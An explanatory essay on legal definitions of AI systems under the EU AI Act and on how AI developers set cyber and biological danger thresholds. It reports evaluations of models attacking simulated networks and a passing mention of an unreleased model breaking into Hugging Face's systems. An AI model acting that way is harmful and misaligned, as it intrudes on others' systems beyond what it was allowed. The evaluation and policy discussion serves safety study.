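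This is a good argument for leaving out software like payroll programs, which companies have run for decades under tax, employment and data protection law. People can also read a short rule and check it by hand, which they can't do with a neural network. The argument is weaker for a program with ten thousand rules that nobody has read in full.

Legislators removed the list and adopted wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to OECD (2024), its members had approved a revised definition in November 2023. Both definitions describe a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, and only as properties that vary between systems. The OECD's definition is also part of a recommendation, so no company can be fined under it.

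The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI differently, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A solver fits that description, but under the Act AI systems also perceive their environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. A hand-written benefits rule fails this second part because a person did the analysis. A solver probably fails it too, since someone usually writes its model before it starts. The Act mostly organises federal research, where a vague definition does little harm.

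Neither the definition nor the recital in the EU's final text mentions search or optimisation. The Commission put them back in its July 2025 guidelines, which list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

### What the guidelines exclude

The European Commission also describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition.

| Excluded group | Commission's example | Why the boundary is unclear |
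|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | a learned model that predicts network traffic to help allocate satellite bandwidth | the excluded system contains a learned model |
| Basic data processing | a database that finds last month's buyers of a product | "sorting" and "searching" also appear among the operations that AI systems use to reason |
| Classical heuristics | a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data | looking ahead is a search method |
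| Simple prediction | forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | a complex model that does no better than an average may fall outside too |

Under these guidelines, Deep Blue would not count as an AI system, although researchers have called it one since 1997. An expert system for medical diagnosis would count, because the Commission gives early systems of this kind as a prominent example of AI. A few pages later, however, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

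The guidelines therefore don't follow the method reading, under which only learned models count. They can exclude a learned model that speeds up a calculation and include a program whose rules came entirely from doctors. Stockfish is hard to classify. The 2019 version resembles the chess program that the Commission excludes. The 2020 version has a neural network, but the Commission also excludes some systems that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" to an optimisation algorithm. That fairly describes what the network does for Stockfish's search.

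The exclusion for simple prediction is very close to a replacement test. It covers any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. This is a sensible way to decide whether to credit a model with an achievement, but it works badly for deciding whether the law should protect people from a model, because one that predicts no better than an average may be the one that needs checking.

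The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. The law firm Matheson complains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* that businesses still can't tell at what point basic computation becomes AI.

### Beds, benefits and a chatbot

Suppose a hospital uses a solver to allocate beds. For each patient *i* and bed *j*, staff set a cost *c*ᵢⱼ, such as the distance from the right specialist ward. The solver sets *x*ᵢⱼ to 1 if the patient gets that bed and 0 otherwise, and minimises

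total cost = sum of *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ over all patients and beds

Each patient must get exactly one bed, and no two patients can share a bed. With 20 patients and 20 beds, there are more than two billion billion possible allocations. People wrote all the formulas, but none of the formulas is a rule assigning a particular patient to bed 12.

This makes the recital's exclusion of human-defined rules a poor fit for the solver, and the Commission lists optimisation among AI techniques. However, the Commission also treats long use as a sign that a system only does basic data processing, and methods for this kind of problem date from the 1950s. One of its excluded examples, allocating satellite bandwidth, is also a lot like allocating beds. But in that example a learned model assists an established method, while the hospital's program is the established method. The solver is probably an AI system, though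 a court could easily disagree.

A system that counts as AI under the law might still face no obligations. The European Commission expects this to be true of the vast majority of AI systems, because most duties apply only to certain uses. One such use is deciding which emergency patients get treated first, which makes a system "high-risk" and brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Moving admitted patients between wards is not obviously one of these uses.

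A program might apply a hand-written rule that pays €150 per child to households earning less than €1,200 a month. The program falls outside the definition of an AI system because it only executes a rule that people defined. Evaluating eligibility for public benefits is a high-risk use, but that matters only if the program is an AI system.

The answer could change if the agency had 400 such rules and loaded them into an inference engine, which chains rules together to reach a conclusion. The Commission counts inference engines as an AI technique. A programmer could write the same 400 rules as ordinary if-statements and calculate the same payment for every family, yet the two programs might be subject to different legal duties. A company could also train a model, copy the pattern it found into a short table of points, and present the table as ordinary software. Companies have more reason to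 do this when the law depends more on technique.

The third program is a language model that takes a nurse's request in ordinary words, writes the bed problem as formulas and calls the solver. This is clearly an AI system, since it uses machine learning and the model does more than speed up the solver. Adding the model removes the doubt about the solver's status without changing how the solver works. The model also adds a source of error, because it can leave out a rule when it translates the request, as happened in the planning experiments by Laule and colleagues.

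The case is harder when a language model writes the benefits rule and is not used again, like the models that wrote heuristics for planners. Even if the code matched a civil servant's line for line, the recital's exclusion, read literally, would not apply, because natural persons would not have been the rule's only authors. The program would still have to infer something to count as AI, and a judge might well say that it doesn't. But the Commission's emphasis on how a system was built gives some support to the argument that it does.

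### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With two pieces of information about a person, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂))

A computer finds the weights *b* by fitting them to past cases, so this is a learned model, though a very small one. An agency could use it to estimate whether a benefits claim is fraudulent.

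*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the Commission's exclusion for optimisation covers linear and logistic regression only when they are used to aid optimisation. Because the exclusion mentions both methods, many readers could take it to mean that regression is never AI. The Commission distinguishes improving a system's computational performance from adjusting the model that makes its decisions, and regression on benefits claims does the latter.

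ICCL also argues that the Commission contradicts the recital. Under the recital, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three is enough. Yet the Commission writes that the excluded optimisation systems can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. One of its reasons, which ICCL calls "bizarre", is that a method has been in established use for many years. ICCL was commenting on the February 2025 version, but the Commission kept these passages in July.

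ICCL's argument is stronger. A method's age doesn't affect whether it wrongly stops someone's benefits, and if age were the test, today's neural networks would eventually stop counting as AI too, which would write the AI effect into law. The guidelines leave room for ICCL's reading, so an agency that relies on the word "regression" to escape the Act is taking a risk.

### Amendments and court cases up to December 2026

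The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged but adds a list of system types for the bodies that will certify high-risk systems. One type is "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The list doesn't define AI, but that entry would make little sense if no search or optimisation program could qualify as an AI system. The list is binding law, unlike the guidelines, so it strengthens the case for counting the bed solver as one.

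The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses, such as evaluating benefits claims, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most high-risk systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption favours old software, whatever technique it uses. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

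The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, but doesn't appear to have interpreted it yet. In its first relevant case, a Bulgarian customer who hadn't paid his bill argued that the phone company Yettel's automatic calculation of fees gave him rights under the Act (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In a second case involving Yettel, the court rejected the Bulgarian court's questions in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible, because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

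Another Bulgarian case concerns software that helped an expert witness write a report for a court. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes what is apparently the same dispute, about a program that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. If the program only applies the laws of motion, the case is a good test of whether ordinary scientific software counts as AI.

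The judges may never rule on that question. In May 2026, Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither the phone bill case nor the expert witness case could yet succeed under the article they rely on, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a roundup from 3 December 2026, Pliauškaitė reported that the first generative AI case to reach the court is about press publishers' rights.

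### Counting the operations used in training

The Act uses a numerical threshold to identify the most powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

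A standard estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Crossing California's threshold would take ten times as many.

A solver can't cross either threshold, because it has no training. Counting the operations it performs when it runs would hardly change that. At ten billion operations a second per core, even the two-day computation on Pythagorean triples comes to about 10¹⁸ operations, millions of times below the EU's figure. But the EU counts computation spent generating synthetic training data, so a solver's work might be included when it produces training examples for a large model.

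The thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. Training at this scale is expensive, so the rule spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

But the figure leaves out much of what determines a system's abilities. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's memory features than without them, though the trained model was the same. The thresholds also exclude the computation used to run a model, which increases when it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. Training methods also improve, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations today may be more capable than one trained with more two years ago. A small model trained on biological data could be more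 dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

These objections are strong against using computation to measure danger, but weaker against using it to decide which models to examine first. The EU's rule is closer to the second use. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California largely lets companies set their own thresholds for assessing dangerous abilities.

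### Regulating a technique or an effect

All these definitions start from the technique the software uses. The alternative is to start from the software's effects on people, as EU data protection law partly does. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, whether or not the program learned from data.

In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a credit agency calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank decided whether to lend. EU Law Radar explains that the court treated the score as an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly on" it. A later case concerns whether an online shop made such a decision when it automatically refused to let some customers pay by instalments because of their credit rating (MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR*, 2025). The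 answer in both cases doesn't depend on whether the software used a neural network or a formula from the 1950s.

The table compares the two approaches for the programs above. The last column assumes that the output significantly affects a person and that nobody meaningfully reviews it.

| Program | AI system under the EU Act? | Above the EU's training threshold? | Automated decision under data protection law? |
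|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that allocates beds | probably | no | yes |
| Hand-written benefits rule | no | no | yes |
| Logistic regression on benefits claims | probably | no | yes |
| Language model that calls a solver | yes | the model may be | yes |

A law that defines AI by technique can miss harmful software, such as that used in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 the government compared people's benefits with their annual income, which it often spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. The government unlawfully raised debts against more than 400,000 people this way. The calculation is a division, which would almost certainly not count as AI under the Commission's guidelines.

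A law that covered every harmful effect of software would have its own problems. It would cover a very large number of spreadsheets, and courts would have to decide which effects are significant. Some duties, such as checking training data for bias, also make sense only for learned models.

Lawmakers can handle that last difficulty without excluding older software altogether. The Act already applies its data-quality rules to high-risk systems that involve no trained model, but only for the data used in testing. Legislators could similarly require every program that decides benefits claims to be tested and open to challenge, and apply the rules on training data only to programs that use a trained model.

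## Should a danger threshold be measured against existing tools?

The EU and California thresholds are based on the computation used in training, but the developers of the most powerful models also set their own thresholds based on what a model can do. They promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. These thresholds are capability milestones with consequences, so it matters whether older software already does the task. A model may not make anyone less safe if it gives criminals an ability they could already download for free ten years ago.

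### Added risk

A model's *added risk* is the difference it makes to the chance of some harm:

added risk = chance of harm with the model and existing tools − chance of harm with existing tools alone

Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a city's payment system. It has to find a flaw in the software and then turn it into a working attack. With existing tools, the group has a 50% chance of finding a flaw and, if it does, a 10% chance of exploiting it. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

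Model A only raises the chance of finding a flaw, to 80%. This brings the overall chance to 8%, an added risk of 3 percentage points. Model B only raises the chance of exploiting a flaw, to 50%. This brings the overall chance to 25%, an added risk of 20 points. B is more dangerous because it helps with the step where the group was most likely to fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for such steps, where AI help would be "necessary or significantly advantageous".

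Model C can carry out the whole attack by itself but succeeds only 4% of the time. It doesn't help this group, which already succeeds more often. But if C lets twenty unskilled groups each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Added risk therefore depends on how good a model is, who can use it, and how cheaply.

It can also be negative. If the city's own engineers use model A to find and fix flaws first, the chance of an attack may fall.

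Nobody knows percentages like these for real disasters, because they are rare. Companies therefore define their thresholds by describing abilities, and some descriptions include a comparison.

### What the companies compare their models with

The table covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

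| Company | Ability | Compared with | Date fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons (High) | tools available in 2021 | yes |
| OpenAI | cyberattacks (High and Critical) | nothing | absolute level |
| OpenAI | speeding up AI research (High) | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | yes |
| Anthropic | helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | not stated | no |
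| Anthropic | replacing the rare experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | yes |
| Google | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | a world without generative AI | no |
| Google | cyberattacks | a world without generative AI | no |

Anthropic's list of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google both have a threshold for fully automating the work of their own AI researchers. This threshold is an absolute level, although each company adds a condition about cost.

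The baselines differ more than they seem to. OpenAI's dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any useful help from a chatbot counts as added capability. Anthropic's dates from 2023 and already includes GPT-4. Google's excludes generative AI from any year but not new classical software. A much better hand-written tool for finding software flaws would therefore make Google's threshold harder to reach but wouldn't change OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

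### OpenAI's "net new" test

Of the three companies, OpenAI comes closest to asking whether ordinary software already makes a danger possible. It tracks a type of danger only if the danger meets five criteria. One is that the danger is "net new", meaning that people cannot bring about the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI also counts changes in scale, type of attacker and cost, so a disaster that only a government could cause before is net new if a model lets a student cause it. The definition is slightly confused about dates, since it refers to what people can "currently" do but gives tools from 2021 as its example.

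OpenAI applies the criterion to types of danger and does not repeat it for each model. Once cyberattacks were on the list, OpenAI could judge models by the thresholds alone, which are defined without reference to existing tools. For instance, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, even if a classical program could do the same.

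OpenAI has begun to replace the framework, but it is unclear whether "net new" will survive. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In August, after an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. The announcement does not mention "net new". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite already in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version, which contains the criterion. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

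### Programs that hunted for flaws before language models

Classical software has long been used to find flaws in other programs. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed random characters into standard Unix programs, a method now called *fuzzing*. Between a quarter and a third of them crashed or froze, and a crash often points to a flaw that an attacker could use. Later versions of fuzzing keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and test small variations of it.

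In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems received the same unfamiliar programs. Each had to find flaws, repair its own copies and show that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies, all without human help. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown, works out which conditions the input must meet to reach a given point in the program, and passes those conditions to a solver like the ones hammers use in mathematics.

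The contest used a stripped-down operating system built for the purpose, which made the task much easier than attacking a real one. Mayhem then competed against teams of human hackers and came last. So by 2016 machines could do every step of the job in an artificial setting, but people were still much better at it.

### What Mythos added

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Sceptics thought the danger was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each of the two steps in an attack.

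The advance was clear in exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

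The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the rise may have come from people searching more. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

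The library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI still thinks Mythos may save people a lot of time, because it can often check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it, and so raises fewer false alarms overall.

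If Epoch AI is right, Mythos looks more like model B than model A. But its review mostly compares Mythos with earlier AI, which is not the comparison OpenAI's "net new" test calls for. A model could be only slightly better than last year's and still far better than anything available in 2021. To measure added risk against classical software, someone would have to give equally skilled teams the same amount of time and the same fuzzing tools, and give only half of them the model.

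The four readings differ on when a machine could first find and exploit flaws by itself. On the outcome reading, Mayhem and its rivals did so in 2016, if the contest's simplified system counts. On the method reading, they don't qualify because they relied on classical techniques, and the milestone came only with language models. Mythos also satisfies the generality reading, since the same model writes essays, while Mayhem could only work on software. On the added-value reading, Mythos clearly helped with exploiting flaws, at least compared with earlier models, but perhaps not much with finding them.

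The outcome reading is a poor choice for a danger threshold. If any machine counts, the milestone was met in 2016 and is no use as a warning about later models. The method reading has the opposite fault, because an attack can harm its victim whether or not the software learned anything. Added value is closer to what a safety policy needs, but it also has a weakness.

### Five steps of four points

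A company promises extra safeguards for any model that adds more than 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of some disaster. With existing tools alone, that chance is 10%. The company then releases five models and compares each with everything available just before it, including its own previous model.

| Release | Chance of disaster | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
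| none | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 14% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18% | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 22% | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 26% | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 30% | 4 | 20 |

No release exceeds the limit of 5, yet the chance of disaster has tripled and the total increase is four times the limit. The company could also avoid the limit on a large advance by splitting it into several small releases.

The same thing can happen without trickery if the five models come from rival companies. Each company can truthfully say that holding back its model would have lowered the risk by only 4 points, because the others' models were already out. That figure correctly measures the difference one release makes, unless the release also pushes a rival to hurry, but it can't serve as a limit on the total risk.

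All three policies allow some comparison with rivals' current models. Google may take into account that other public models are equally capable and less well protected, since it considers its own release likely to add little risk in that case. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

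Anthropic has moved furthest in this direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 version no longer aims to meet such a standard regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy partly guards against the five-step problem, since Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Its board and its independent trust must also both approve the risk report if the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

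### A fixed date or an absolute level

Measuring from a fixed date solves the problem in the table. By the second release, the total gain since the start is 8 points, which is over the limit, so the safeguards are due then.

A baseline fixed at one date becomes less useful over time. To test a model against the tools of 2021, researchers need volunteers who work without AI, which is hard now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Classical tools also improve. If better fuzzing alone had raised the chance of disaster to 20% by the time of the fourth release, the first four releases would be responsible for 6 points, but measuring from the fixed date would attribute 16 to them. After enough years, almost every new model will be over the limit, so the threshold will no longer help anyone tell them apart.

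An absolute level needs no baseline. If the company acts whenever the total chance passes 15%, the second release triggers the safeguards here too. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is also absolute, though it describes an ability instead of a probability. OpenAI first put it to real use in 2026, without having to work out what Mayhem or Mythos could do. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and experts watched it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development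 and added safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

But somebody has to choose the level and defend it, and ordinary tools might cross it without AI. In the example with better fuzzing, the chance of disaster reaches 20% without any models, and holding models back would not bring it below 15%. A developer may then make sacrifices to hold its models back and achieve little, which is Anthropic's complaint.

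An absolute level can also miss added risk if it describes the wrong capability. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks requires a model to automate certain kinds of attack. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that models might help human attackers enormously before they automate anything. Model B, for example, can't automate a complete attack because it can't find a flaw for itself, but it makes the group five times as likely to succeed.

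Where a model mainly helps people do harm, as with novices and biological weapons, it seems better to set the threshold relative to the tools available on a fixed date. Where the model acts by itself, an absolute level of capability seems better. Comparison with the latest rival model is still useful for explaining a decision, as long as it can't cancel the trigger. When a baseline becomes too old to test, a company could move the date forward and carry over the increase measured so far. If it moved the baseline to the third release in the table, for example, it would still count the 12 points already added toward the limit of 5.

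### The model alone or with its tools

A scaffold can raise a model's score a great deal, as on ARC-AGI-3, so it could easily determine whether a model reaches a danger threshold. Attackers will use whatever works best, and AI companies try to test for that. OpenAI uses the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Google adds scaffolding and extra computation to estimate what people are likely to build with the model. Since 2024, Anthropic has aimed to match the effort it expects from adversaries.

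The UK government's AI Security Institute does much the same in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It used a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The institute gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was still improving as it approached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

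Such a test gives only a provisional result. Mythos could not complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in the institute's first evaluation, but Epoch AI reports that the stronger version released in April succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model tested with the best available scaffold can be below the threshold on the day of its release and above it six months later, because someone has written a better scaffold. OpenAI promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. Reassessment is enough for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can still add safeguards or withdraw access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to allow in advance for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.
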